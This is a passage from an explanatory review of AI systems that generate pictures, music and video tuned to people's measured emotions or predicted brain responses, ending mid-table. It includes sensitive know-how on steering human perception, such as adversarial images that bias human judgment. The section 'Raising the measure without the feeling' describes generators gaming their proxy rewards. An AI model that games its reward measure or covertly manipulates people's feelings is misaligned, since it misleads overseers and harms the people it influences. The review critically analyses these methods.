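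In a 2013 paper, Verwijmeren and colleagues also reported that warning people about the flashes weakened the effect, whether the warning came before or after the exposure. This fits Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence. But a notice may not protect the customers of a pulse-tuned app, because slow music can slow a person's walk whether or not they know why it is playing.

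## How does a generative system learn which stimuli move people?

Like the shop experiments, most trials of music for health don't adapt to anyone's reactions, according to the critical review *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (2026). Patients hear either a standard program or their own favorites, fixed before the trial starts. A closed loop instead runs many small experiments in a row and changes the stimuli between them.

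Suppose a system is meant to make pictures that cheer people up. It generates a batch of, say, ten pictures, shows them to people and records a score for each, such as a rating from 0 to 1. It then adjusts how it generates the next batch so that pictures like the highest-scoring ones become more likely, and repeats the cycle until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out. Most systems also include some untried kinds of picture in every batch, because a system that only varies its early successes can't find better pictures that are unlike them.

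Systems differ in what the update changes. Some only change which items they select from a stock of existing stimuli. Others change the request they send to the generator, for example by asking for a slower tempo, without changing the generator itself. Others adjust the generator's internal parameters, so that the same request later produces different pictures.

### What to measure

*Affective computing* is the field that builds systems to detect, simulate or influence human emotion. Its instruments measure feelings indirectly, by recording things that feelings affect but that many other causes affect too.

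| Measure | Cost | Main sources of noise | What it shows about feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Cheap, but each one interrupts the person | Boredom, different uses of the scale, a wish to please the experimenter | What people report, including whether the feeling is pleasant |
| Clicks and viewing time | Almost free once a product has users | Accidents, habit, page layout | Interest, which may come from pleasure, worry or confusion |
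| Pulse and skin response | A watch, a finger sensor or a radar | Movement, temperature, caffeine | Arousal, but little about valence |
| Facial movement | A camera and software | Lighting, speech, head position | Some indication of valence, weak evidence of a particular emotion |
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp) | A headset, and often calibration for each person | Blinks, muscle activity, differences between people | Whatever a decoder has learned to associate with the signal |

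Commercial feeds tune on clicks at enormous scale because they are so cheap, but a click records a choice and not a feeling.

Bodily measures are getting easier to collect. *BREATH* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a radar that picks up heart rate and breathing without touching the listener. A language model turns the readings into musical instructions, such as a tempo and a traditional Chinese scale, and an audio generator plays the result. The tests show that changes in the body can change the music. A feedback loop also requires the music to change the body, which has to be shown separately.

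Skin conductance also does not always track how much pleasure people feel. *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) cites two drug experiments on chills, the shivers that people sometimes get from music. In one, a drug that boosts dopamine signaling produced more chills and pleasure than a drug that blocks it, with no significant difference in skin conductance. In the other, an opioid drug raised skin conductance without changing the chills people reported. A system that tuned music using skin conductance would have missed the difference in chills and pleasure in the first experiment and wrongly inferred stronger chills in the second.

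EEG doesn't remove the faults of ratings, because an EEG decoder has to learn from labeled examples, and the labels are usually ratings. The decoder also adds errors of its own. With minimal hardware, the signal may be too poor to use. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) describes a loop that generated music from the signals of two forehead electrodes, and its developers concluded that their data do not support a claim of successful emotion decoding. Such systems are also hard to compare. *From Predefined Auditory Stimuli to Brain-Guided Generative Auditory Neuroscience* (2026) cites a systematic review of music-based neurofeedback that found inconsistent outcome measures and inconsistent accounts of how the method works.

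### The dispute over faces

Software that reads emotion from faces first detects *action units*, the individual muscle movements catalogued in the standard Facial Action Coding System, and then maps combinations of them to emotions. For example, a raised inner brow, a lowered brow and drooping lip corners together count as sadness. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026) notes that most tools detect only some of the action units, and that which ones they detect varies by tool. Version 8 of FaceReader, one of the most widely used programs, detects 20 of the 46.

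Psychologists mainly dispute the second stage. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people make the expected face more often than chance would predict, but the link is unreliable because people in the same emotional state move their faces in many ways. The link also isn't specific, because a scowl can mean concentration or confusion as well as anger. The review also found that researchers had not adequately documented the effects of context and culture. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes Barrett's estimate that angry people scowl only about 25 percent of the time.

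Later work has mostly supported the criticism. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analyzed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. The paper also reports a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the predicted expression appeared 22 percent of the time and the correlation between emotion and expression was 0.31.

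The best evidence on the other side is a much larger 2024 experiment, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. It analyzed 45,231 recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to 2,185 short videos. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, despite large differences between individuals.

These findings are compatible. The large experiment has about 21 recordings per video, so many individual quirks average out. A weak link between facial expression and feeling may be enough to rank videos by how a crowd reacts, but far too weak to show how one viewer feels about one video. An advertiser who films thousands of test viewers might therefore learn something useful from their faces, while an app that tunes itself to one customer's face would learn much more slowly and make more mistakes.

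Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, show that a smile is weak evidence of which pleasant emotion someone is feeling. They filmed 163 Dutch speakers alone in a room, telling true stories about 22 positive emotions, from awe to schadenfreude. Five of the emotions had no characteristic facial movement, and nine had movements that didn't include distinctive smiling. Even for amusement, smiles appeared in 89 percent of clips, but the paper's figures imply that they appeared in about 74 percent of all clips. If all 22 emotions are equally likely beforehand, seeing a smile raises the probability of amusement from 4.5 percent to only about 5.5 percent. Smiles are probably better evidence of whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, but this experiment didn't test that.

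The same study also found problems in the first stage, where FaceReader reached acceptable agreement with a trained human coder on only 10 of the 25 movements it detects. The study used just one human coder, so some of the disagreement may have come from that coder's mistakes.

### MindPilot

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, describe a closed loop for pictures that can run on either EEG or ratings. They state its objective as

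u* = argmax sim(f(g(u)), y_target).

Here *u* is a picture and *g* is the brain, or a stand-in for it, which turns the picture into an EEG signal. The function *f* extracts features from that signal, and *y_target* holds the target features. The similarity, *sim*, reaches its maximum of 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction. The system searches for the picture *u\** with the highest similarity. No term in this formula stands for a feeling, so any effect on how people feel depends on somebody having chosen target features associated with that feeling.

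The search begins with a pool of *N* pictures, each with a score of 1/*N*. In every round the system draws some pictures, measures their similarity to the target, and updates the scores of the best ones:

intermediate score = (1 − α) × old score + α × new similarity.

Li and colleagues set α, the weight on the new similarity, to 0.1. If a picture has a score of 0.10 and a new similarity of 0.80, its score rises to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.17. The small weight limits how much a single noisy reading can affect the search.

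The next step spreads some of the reward to similar pictures, since if one beach picture worked, another might. Each picture keeps 90 percent of its own score, and every picture in the pool gets a share of the winners' scores, slightly larger if it resembles them. In a pool of 600 pictures each share is tiny, so the score of 0.17 becomes about 0.153. The system then draws the next round of pictures with probabilities proportional to *e* raised to each score.

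The search would narrow very slowly under these formulas. A picture with a score of 0.153 is only about 17 percent more likely to come up than one with a score of zero, and a picture with a perfect score of 1 is only 2.7 times as likely. The working code evidently does more than the formulas describe, since the appendix mentions an extra penalty term and a constant that multiplies the probabilities of good pictures. The value of α matters very little. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9 and left the spreading weight at 0.1, the result on their validation data didn't change.

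Searching a pool can't produce anything new, so MindPilot also includes an image generator. To steer it, the system needs to know which changes to a picture would raise the score, and nobody can calculate that for a human brain. Li and colleagues use a surrogate model called a Gaussian process, which estimates the score of an untried picture from the scores of similar pictures:

estimated score = k(z, Z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

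The formula represents each picture as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarizes its content. The term *k(z, Z)* holds the similarity of the new picture *z* to each picture already tried, *K* holds the similarities among those earlier pictures, and *y* holds their scores. The constant λ allows for noise, and *I* is the identity matrix. The estimate is a weighted sum of past scores, in which pictures more similar to the new one generally count for more. A computer can calculate the slope of this formula, which it can't do for a brain. The system takes a small step toward a higher estimated score, and the generator makes a picture at that point. The system also blends the embeddings of successful pictures, keeps the originals, and adds unused pictures from the pool so that the search doesn't get stuck.

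Most of the experiments replaced live participants with a network that predicts EEG from a picture. In one set of simulations, average similarity to the target was 0.60 for random pictures, 0.74 after the first step and 0.85 at the best step. More than half of the gain came in the first step, which Li and colleagues label open-loop. Reporting the best step instead of the last one also makes the system look better. A separate simulation included a useful control in which the generator ran without guidance. Guided pictures resembled the hidden target picture more than unguided ones did (0.71 against 0.57), but the EEG score, which the system was trying to raise, improved much less (0.546 against 0.524).

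Ten people then took part in two live tasks. In the first, each participant memorized a picture and looked at a series of others while the system used their EEG to search for the memorized one. Participants rated the pictures as more similar to their target as the rounds went on. Li and colleagues excluded four of the ten from a further analysis of this task because of poor recordings, but gave no numerical cutoff for "poor".

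In the second task, participants saw each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 for sad or unpleasant to 1 for happy or pleasant. Over ten steps, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The feedback was these ratings rather than EEG, so the result doesn't show that a system can use EEG to steer emotions.

The emotion task also had no control group, and the unguided comparison in the appendix covers only simulated EEG. Without a control, it is hard to tell how much the optimization contributed, because the task drew on a pool of 127 pictures, mostly taken from standard sets of emotional images. Suppose a participant would rate half of the pool at 0.30 and the other half at 0.60. The average would start at 0.45 and reach 0.60 as soon as the system stopped showing the lower-rated half, even if it never made a new picture. Participants also knew the goals of the study,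 which may have raised their ratings. The loop probably found pictures that people liked better, but there is no evidence that it made pictures more moving than the best ones already in the pool, or that participants' moods were better an hour later.

### EmoFeedback²

Adjusting a generator's parameters can take many thousands of scores, too many to collect from live ratings. *EmoFeedback²* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human raters with a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. A user supplies a description, such as "a street in the evening", and a target valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 9. The system then tries to make a picture that conveys that feeling.

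Shu and colleagues first trained the vision-language model to predict how people score pictures. At least five people had rated each of the 14,563 training pictures for valence and arousal. The researchers rewarded the model when its prediction fell within 0.5 points of the average rating. After training, its agreement with human ratings was 0.82 for valence and 0.78 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for a general-purpose model.

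The trained model then supplied the reward signal for the image generator. For each request the generator makes eight pictures, the model scores them against the target, and the system compares each reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of the eight pictures are close enough to the target to earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two successes get an advantage of about 1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. The system adjusts the generator to make pictures like the two successes more likely. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator keep the system from ruining the pictures to raise the reward. If all eight pictures earn the same reward, the system learns nothing from that group.

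Shu and colleagues also use the vision-language model after training. It compares the best and worst of eight generated images and rewrites the prompt to bring out the intended emotion. They repeat this for three rounds.

On the main test set, the average valence error was 0.51 points, against 0.98 for the best rival system, as measured by a second scoring model that wasn't used for the rewards. Shu and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate pictures made from 100 requests without seeing the targets. By their ratings, the valence error was 0.62, against 0.93 for the best rival, so people could see much of the improvement. The arousal results are less encouraging. The lead over the best rival was 0.36 points on one test set and 0.31 on the other by the scoring model, but only 0.18 by human ratings. The generator may partly have learned to improve its scores from models in ways that people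 don't notice, although the 100 requests were a small sample and could differ from the full sets.

The human raters judged which emotion each picture conveys, but a picture may produce a different emotion in the viewer. A holiday photograph can look joyful and leave a tired commuter envious. EmoFeedback² optimizes how joyful a picture looks, and Shu and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became happier.

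### A closed loop for music

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, built a similar system for music. It estimates a listener's valence and arousal from EEG, and a language model with a small library on music therapy turns the estimate into a plan for tempo, loudness and texture. A music generator then carries out the plan. After the listener has heard the result, the system estimates their state again and sets an intermediate target:

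next target = current state + α × (goal − current state).

If the listener's valence is 4, the goal is 7 and α is 0.5, the system next aims for 5.5. This rule adapts to the listener's state but keeps no record of which music worked. If slow piano failed in the last round, the system may try it again. MindMelody changes its requests but not the generator. MindPilot's emotion task did learn from people's reactions, but it also left the generator's parameters unchanged, while EmoFeedback² changed the parameters without asking an audience. None of the three changes a generator's parameters in response to live human reactions.

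Zhang and colleagues compared their system, MindMelody, with simpler versions of it and with a playlist chosen by a person, without telling listeners which was which. Listeners rated the playlist more natural (4.34 against 4.12 out of 5) but MindMelody slightly more helpful (4.18 against 4.01). MindMelody also raised valence slightly more (0.22 against 0.18).

That last comparison is weak because nobody asked listeners how pleasant they felt before and after. The system estimated the change from EEG, and for people outside its training data, its valence estimates reached an agreement of only 0.43 with their own ratings. Zhang and colleagues call the study a pilot and don't report how many listeners took part. A better test would also play each listener music that the system had made for somebody else. If that worked equally well, the effect might be due to the generator, but not to the feedback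 loop.

### Why the winner disappoints

Any system that picks the best of many candidates tends to overrate its choice, even if the measure is unbiased. Suppose ten songs are equally good, and every listener would rate each of them 50 out of 100 on average. The measured averages will still differ, because listeners have good and bad days. If this noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top song will score about 65, because the highest of ten such readings lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. New listeners would still be expected to rate the winning song 50.

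The song didn't change between the tests. The company chose it partly because of a lucky result in the first test, and that luck doesn't carry over to the second. The significant results that journals prefer to publish are inflated for the same reason.

The error grows with the number of candidates, to about 2.5 standard deviations for the best of 100 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. This matters more for generated stimuli than for human-made ones, because generating a thousand songs costs very little, while paying listeners costs as much as before. A company that spreads a fixed number of listeners over more songs also gets a noisier score for each song.

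Real candidates usually differ somewhat in quality, and then part of the lead survives. With bell-shaped distributions, the fraction that survives is

variance in true quality / (variance in true quality + variance of the noise).

If quality and noise contribute equally to the variance in the songs' scores, half of the winner's lead is real. If noise contributes four times as much as quality, only a fifth is. The shop experiments suggest that decent pieces of background music may differ only slightly, so a company that tunes its music should expect most of the gain it measured to disappear.

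Loops can correct these errors by measuring promising candidates again, but using only some of the new readings can bias the scores. MindPilot's formula adds a new reading to a picture's score only if the picture was among the best in the current round. Lucky readings therefore count toward the score, while unlucky ones are usually left out, and the picture gets only the small reduction applied to every picture. The low weight of 0.1 reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The safest remedy is to make no further changes to the winning stimulus, test it once more on new people alongside an ordinary stimulus, and report only that result.

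### Raising the measure without the feeling

A retest can rule out luck, but it can't show that the system was measuring the right thing. Bright light makes people narrow their eyes, and FaceReader uses movement of the same muscles to detect genuine smiles. Manokara and colleagues mention that such software also tends to mistake shadows for muscle movements. A generator rewarded for smiles could learn to produce pictures bright enough to make viewers squint, or pictures that light their faces so that the shadows register as smiles. These pictures would score higher in every retest without making viewers any happier.

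Other measures have similar weaknesses. Sudden loud notes raise the pulse whether or not listeners enjoy them. People rate stimuli by comparing them with earlier ones, so a system could improve its later scores by starting with something very unpleasant. With EEG, a stimulus might score well by making people blink. MindPilot's live system left out the standard method for removing signals from eye movements and muscle activity because that method needs too much computing to run in real time. Li and colleagues also note that quite different pictures can produce similar EEG responses, so producing the target signal doesn't guarantee the intended experience.

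This can happen without the system planning it, because its reward depends on the measure, which depends only partly on feeling. If the other influences on the measure are easier to change, the search will tend to change those. The 0.31 correlation between emotions and expressions gives a rough idea of how much feeling is lost by optimizing for expression. If stimuli followed the same pattern, one that scored two standard deviations above average on facial expression would be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average on feeling. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the correlation comes from faces that nobody was trying to influence, and optimization favors cases in which expression and feeling don't match.

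Kondoh and colleagues' experiment allows a direct comparison between a measure of pleasure and the feeling itself. Participants first listened to three songs that had given them chills before and three that another participant had chosen, while the researchers recorded EEG from inside the ear. The researchers used these recordings to train a decoder for each person to tell the two kinds of song apart, and treated its output as a measure of pleasure. A second model predicted pleasure from a song's sound and ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts. Each person then heard four playlists, two meant to increase pleasure and two meant to reduce it. In one playlist of each kind, the EEG decoder updated the ranking after every song, so the listener's brain activity influenced which songs came next.

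Decoded pleasure was clearly higher when the pleasant playlist was updated using EEG than when it was not. Reported pleasure was also higher, at 69 against 60 out of 100, but with only 20 listeners the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44), and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 22. Chills averaged 10.5 with updates and 9.5 without, which was not a significant difference either. It is therefore unclear whether the updates increased the pleasure listeners felt. Listeners on average enjoyed the pleasant playlist without updates more than the two playlists meant to reduce pleasure, though not significantly, but the decoder scored it no higher than those two.

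One possible reason is that the decoder learned to detect familiarity instead of pleasure. People already knew the songs they chose for themselves, while many of the other participant's songs were probably less familiar, so a decoder trained on that contrast could learn to detect recognition as easily as enjoyment. If it did, a loop built on it would drift toward songs that sound familiar. Testing more listeners would not reveal the mistake if the experimenters looked only at the decoder's output. They would need a second measure that the loop had never used as a reward, which in this case was asking people whether they had enjoyed the music.

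## Can a model of human perception replace the audience?

EmoFeedback² avoided the cost of live ratings by using a *surrogate model*, which predicts people's reactions. MindPilot's simulations used an *encoding model*, a surrogate that predicts the brain activity a stimulus will produce.

A model can evaluate far more images than people could view in a scanner. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) started from 1,000 pictures and adjusted each one 300 times, repeating the search for six brain regions in each of eight people. That makes 14.4 million candidates. Showing them to people at one every three seconds would take 12,000 hours of scanning.

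An encoding model can replace an audience only if it correctly predicts the brain's response and that response indicates what people will feel or do. Its predictions also have to be accurate for stimuli unlike its training data, because a search for high scores also finds stimuli that the model scores too highly.

### Predicting a brain scan

To build an encoding model, researchers scan people while they watch or listen to something, and then train a program to predict the scans from the material. Meta released one of the largest, TRIBE v2, in March 2026. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, explain how it works. Three existing AI models turn the video, the soundtrack and the transcript into lists of numbers, twice for every second of material. Another network combines 100 seconds of these numbers and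 predicts fMRI activity once a second, at 20,484 points on the brain's surface. (d'Ascoli and colleagues also predict activity in eight deeper regions, but much less accurately.) Only this last network learns. During training, a computer compares its predictions with real scans and adjusts it to reduce

average of (predicted activity − measured activity)².

Blood flow peaks about five seconds after a stimulus, so the computer compares each prediction with the scan from five seconds later.

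d'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on about 452 hours of brain scans from 25 people and kept about 666 hours from another 695 people for testing. Four people who watched *Friends* and four films supplied about 60 percent of the training hours. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) mentions more than 700 volunteers, and The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* incorrectly reports that the model trained on all of them.

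Even so, the model did well on people outside its training data. In the best-recorded test set, which includes 176 people, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median participant's own scan. An advertiser who wants to know how a crowd's brains respond would therefore learn more from the model than from scanning one typical viewer. Still, a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in the group's response.

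The predictions also lack some basic features of real brain activity. Objects on the left of a person's view activate a different part of the visual cortex from objects on the right, and high notes activate a different part of the auditory cortex from low notes. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) found neither pattern in TRIBE v2's predictions, although the same method detected both in an artificial model that contained them. d'Ascoli and colleagues had expected trouble with position because they average the video features over the whole frame to save memory, but no comparable design choice explains the missing pitch pattern.

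The model did much better on motion. Of the 1 percent of points with the strongest predicted response to moving dots, 22 percent lay in the brain's known motion area, which covers 0.42 percent of the surface. A system that used these predictions to tune videos might therefore get useful guidance about movement but little about where to place things in the frame. One that tuned melodies might get poor guidance about pitch. The model can't guide the design of scents or vibrations because it has no input for smell or touch.

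Concept2Brain, which predicts EEG responses to images, comes closer to predicting emotion. Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) trained it on recordings from 88 people who looked at 360 photographs. For most photographs held back from training, the predicted and recorded signals correlated above 0.6. The lowest correlation, −0.2, was for an erotic photograph. Santos-Mayo and colleagues suspect that content-safety guardrails kept the underlying image model from capturing what the photograph showed.

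They also predicted responses to 1,078 other pictures with known arousal ratings. These responses included the *late positive potential*, a change in voltage that is usually larger for emotional pictures. Its predicted size had a correlation of 0.23 with the ratings, accounting for about 5 percent of their variation. A model that reproduces a brain signal fairly well can still predict feelings poorly.

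### Pictures aimed at a brain region

NeuroVolve uses an encoding model in reverse, to find a picture that should produce a chosen brain response. It first converts a starting picture into an embedding, the kind of numerical summary that MindPilot also uses. The encoding model predicts the brain's response to that embedding, and the user decides what to maximize, for example

score = average response in region A − average response in region B.

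The computer calculates which small change to the embedding would raise the score, makes the change, and repeats this several hundred times. An image generator then turns the embedding into a picture. When Chen and colleagues maximized the response of a region that specializes in faces, a picture of a cat gradually became a picture of human faces. When they also minimized the response of a region that specializes in places, the faces appeared against plain backgrounds.

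Chen and colleagues checked such pictures with a second encoding model that had not guided the search, and this model also predicted the intended responses. The check is only partly independent, because both models were trained on the same eight people's scans and could share errors.

They then tested pictures on six new people in a scanner, targeting the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. They started with 65 photographs whose predicted amygdala response was near zero, and used NeuroVolve to make two versions of each, one with a higher predicted response and one with a lower. For comparison, they searched a library of 72,000 photographs for the 65 with the highest predicted responses and the 65 with the lowest. Each participant saw all 325 pictures twice.

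The pictures meant to raise the response, mostly faces with strong expressions, produced more amygdala activity than the photographs they started from (p < 0.001). The pictures meant to lower it, mostly buildings and vehicles, produced somewhat less, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Neither set differed significantly from the corresponding photographs in the library.

This is good evidence that an encoding model can help steer a response in people whose data was not used to train it. But choosing from a large stock of photographs worked about as well as generating new pictures. The experiment was also small, and its main statistics compare pictures rather than people, so it shows little about how much the effect varies between people. Amygdala activity also doesn't identify a feeling, and many of the faces that raised it were smiling.

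NeuroVolve can also tailor pictures to one person's brain. Pictures made for the same person resembled each other more than pictures made for different people did, but Chen and colleagues checked this mostly with models. They do report that in their earlier work, individually tailored pictures produced stronger responses in some visual regions than generic ones did.

*NEvo* (2026) extends the approach to video by evolving the descriptions that a generator turns into clips. Its developers have tested it only against an encoding model and say they still need to scan human viewers. They acknowledge that the videos may reflect the model's biases as well as the brain's preferences.

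### Videos made to be remembered

An advertiser usually cares less about a brain response than about what follows from it, such as whether viewers remember the advertisement. MemCrafter, a text-to-video system from November 2026, uses predicted brain activity for that purpose. Dang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Remembering*, first generate a five-second clip from a written prompt. TRIBE v2 predicts the brain's response, and the system averages it over the clip within each brain region. It then calculates

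memorability = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + b.

Each *r* is the average response of one region, and each *w* is a weight showing how strongly that region's response is associated with a clip being remembered. Dang and colleagues estimated the weights and the constant *b* from VideoMem, a collection of clips whose memorability other researchers had measured in people.

A language model receives the score and each region's contribution to it, then rewrites the prompt. A second model checks that the new clip still fits the original request. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the clip with the best combined score for memorability and fit. In one case, a request for a red fox leaping through snow became a close-up of a fox plunging face-first into a drift.

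Average memorability rose from 0.759 for clips made from the original prompts to 0.908 on the system's own measure. It rose only from 0.847 to 0.871 on a separate memorability model not used in the tuning. The two scales may not be equivalent, but this is the pattern to expect if the system partly exploited errors in its own measure.

Dang and colleagues also tested the videos on 30 people, who watched a stream of clips and pressed a key whenever one repeated. The viewers recognized 85.00 percent of MemCrafter's clips and 77.14 percent of clips from Seedance-2.5, a commercial video generator. But MemCrafter's clips came from a different generator, LTX-2.5, so MemCrafter's advantage could be due to the generator, the 20 rounds of rewriting and selection, or the brain predictions. A fair test of the brain predictions would replace TRIBE v2 with an ordinary video model and keep everything else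 the same.

Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, made a similar comparison on existing clips. TRIBE v2 bases its visual predictions on features from a general video model, and those features might predict memorability just as well on their own. On 820 clips from VideoMem, the brain predictions did slightly better, correlating with measured memorability at 0.415, against 0.368 for the video features. On 499 clips from another collection, Memento10k, they did worse (0.544 against 0.594). The advantage on VideoMem held up under several further checks, but it was an unplanned finding, because Rodrigues had planned to look for an advantage on Memento10k.

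Rodrigues also trained predictors on VideoMem and tested them on Memento10k. The correlation was 0.139 for the brain predictions and 0.450 for the video features. MemCrafter's weights may also carry over poorly, because it learns them from VideoMem and then applies them to a different kind of clip, which it generates itself. But Rodrigues used a somewhat different fitting method, so MemCrafter's weights might carry over better.

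### Which moments do viewers replay?

In July 2026, Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether predicted brain activity forecasts what viewers do. YouTube shows a curve for many videos that marks the moments people replay most. Sahu and Pandey ran TRIBE on the first minute of 48 videos and reduced each second of predicted activity to one number:

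strength = √(average of squared activity over all 20,484 points).

People often replay the opening of a video whatever it contains, so Sahu and Pandey removed the smooth trend over time from the curves for predicted activity and replays before comparing them. The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.15. The loudness of the soundtrack had a similar correlation with replays, at 0.040. Even at the top of the interval, predicted activity would account for only about 2 percent of the variation in replays.

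A single number for the whole brain loses a lot of information, so the researchers also trained a program to look for any pattern in the predicted activity that went with replays. It learned from 47 videos, predicted the curve for the remaining one, and reached a correlation of 0.47. That result was an artifact of replay curves tending to have similar shapes, since a program that ignored the brain predictions and guessed the average curve of the other videos also reached 0.47. With a more flexible correction for time, the correlation fell to 0.14, about the same as the predictions' correlation with the curves of unrelated videos (0.15).

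Sahu and Pandey describe their model as the first TRIBE, which won a 2025 contest in predicting brain responses to films. But they ran the released version of TRIBE v2, so their result applies to the newer model. The released version predicts a single average response for everybody. They suspect that this averaging removes the differences between people and between moments that are needed to forecast behavior.

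All 48 videos in the study were already popular, with at least 80,000 views each, so the results can't show whether the model could distinguish popular videos from unpopular ones. The predictions also didn't cover the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in reward. Finally, the study might have missed a small effect. Sahu and Pandey ran an *equivalence test*, which can show that an effect is smaller than a stated bound. The test did not establish that the correlation was below 0.1, but the data make a correlation above about 0.14 unlikely.

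Researchers who measured real brain activity have had more success. Sahu and Pandey cite studies from 2012 and 2017 in which activity in reward-related regions predicted which songs became popular, which crowdfunding projects succeeded, and which *New York Times* articles people shared. These findings are compatible with the replay result because they concern which item succeeds rather than which moment people return to, and they rely partly on deep brain regions that the replay study left out.

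In the closest earlier result, a 2014 study found that audiences preferred material that produced more similar brain activity across viewers. To imitate this, Sahu and Pandey built separate encoding models for four people and measured how closely the models' predictions agreed at each moment. Agreement didn't predict replays either (r = −0.04).

Measured activity also has an advantage that better encoding models can't remove. A scan records how a particular person reacted, including effects of their memories and tastes that nobody could work out from the video. An encoding model of the average viewer uses only the video, so its prediction can't contain information that the video lacks. At best, the prediction makes information in the video easier to use, as it may have done on VideoMem.

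### Images computed to fool networks

Object-recognition networks, which learn from labeled photographs, can serve as surrogates without predicting brain activity. Stimuli optimized on them can influence people. An *adversarial image* is a picture with small, calculated changes that make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed changes that made a set of ten networks misclassify images, for example by mistaking cats for dogs. No pixel changed by more than 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People could see the changes, but with enough time they could still recognize the cat.

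The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern disturbs the picture about as much but mostly fails to fool the networks. They found that the calculated changes influenced people's answers. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an effect size of d = 0.66 for an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than for the control pictures (95 percent interval).

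Some of those errors may have occurred because the changes hid useful details. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with smaller changes and no time limit. In one, participants saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelet. Changes to one version made networks lean toward "cat", and changes to the other made them lean toward "truck". In some blocks participants had to pick the more catlike omelet, and in others the more trucklike one. Their answers to both questions tended to agree with the networks, so they weren't simply choosing the less distorted picture.

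The bias was reliable but tiny. When no pixel changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, participants agreed with the networks 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The effect size, d = 0.18, compares the average bias with the variation between participants, so it isn't comparable with the effect sizes for music and scent in shops. A network that had played no part in making the changes agreed 85.3 percent of the time, so anyone who tested such pictures only on a second network would badly overestimate their effect on people.

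*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, however, reports that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied a lot between participants and pictures, and fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of pictures and the answers on offer. Participants often seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as color. Forcing people to choose between two answers may also give weak cues an influence they wouldn't have in ordinary life. In a separate task, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people who saw a single altered picture seldom misidentified it.

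Veerabadran and colleagues still regard the effect as a possible risk, because software could automatically apply such changes to huge numbers of pictures, and a bias too small to matter for one viewer could matter across a population. But their changes affected which animal or object a picture resembled, and the researchers leave open whether similar changes could make a politician's face look more trustworthy.

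## Do machine-made images, music, scents and vibrations move people as much as human-made ones?

The simplest way to test a generator is to present people with machine-made and human-made stimuli and compare their reactions, which requires no surrogate model. Researchers have done this for pictures, music and video, but much less for smell and touch.

A tie in such a test would matter in practice because a generator can produce thousands of pictures or tunes for less than the cost of commissioning one. But a tie would not show that optimized stimuli move people more than human-made ones. In most of these experiments, the generator only followed a written request, and nobody used the audience's reactions to improve the result. The experiments therefore provide a rough baseline for optimization but don't measure how much it could increase the emotional effect.

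### Emotional photographs

Psychologists who want to make people feel fear or joy in a laboratory usually show them photographs from standard collections. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated pictures could evoke emotions as well. They chose 284 pictures that had produced strong reactions in earlier research, along with some neutral ones. A language model described each picture, and image generators such as Midjourney made new pictures from the descriptions.

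In the first of six experiments, 589 people each looked at 12 standard pictures and 12 generated ones, for four seconds per picture. They then rated how strongly they felt each of a dozen states on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating for the emotion each picture was meant to produce.

| Intended emotion | Generated | Standard | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 5.08 | 4.53 | 0.29 |
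| Awe | 4.97 | 4.59 | 0.20 |
| Nurturant love | 4.70 | 4.39 | 0.15 |
| Fear | 4.76 | 4.66 | 0.05 (not significant) |
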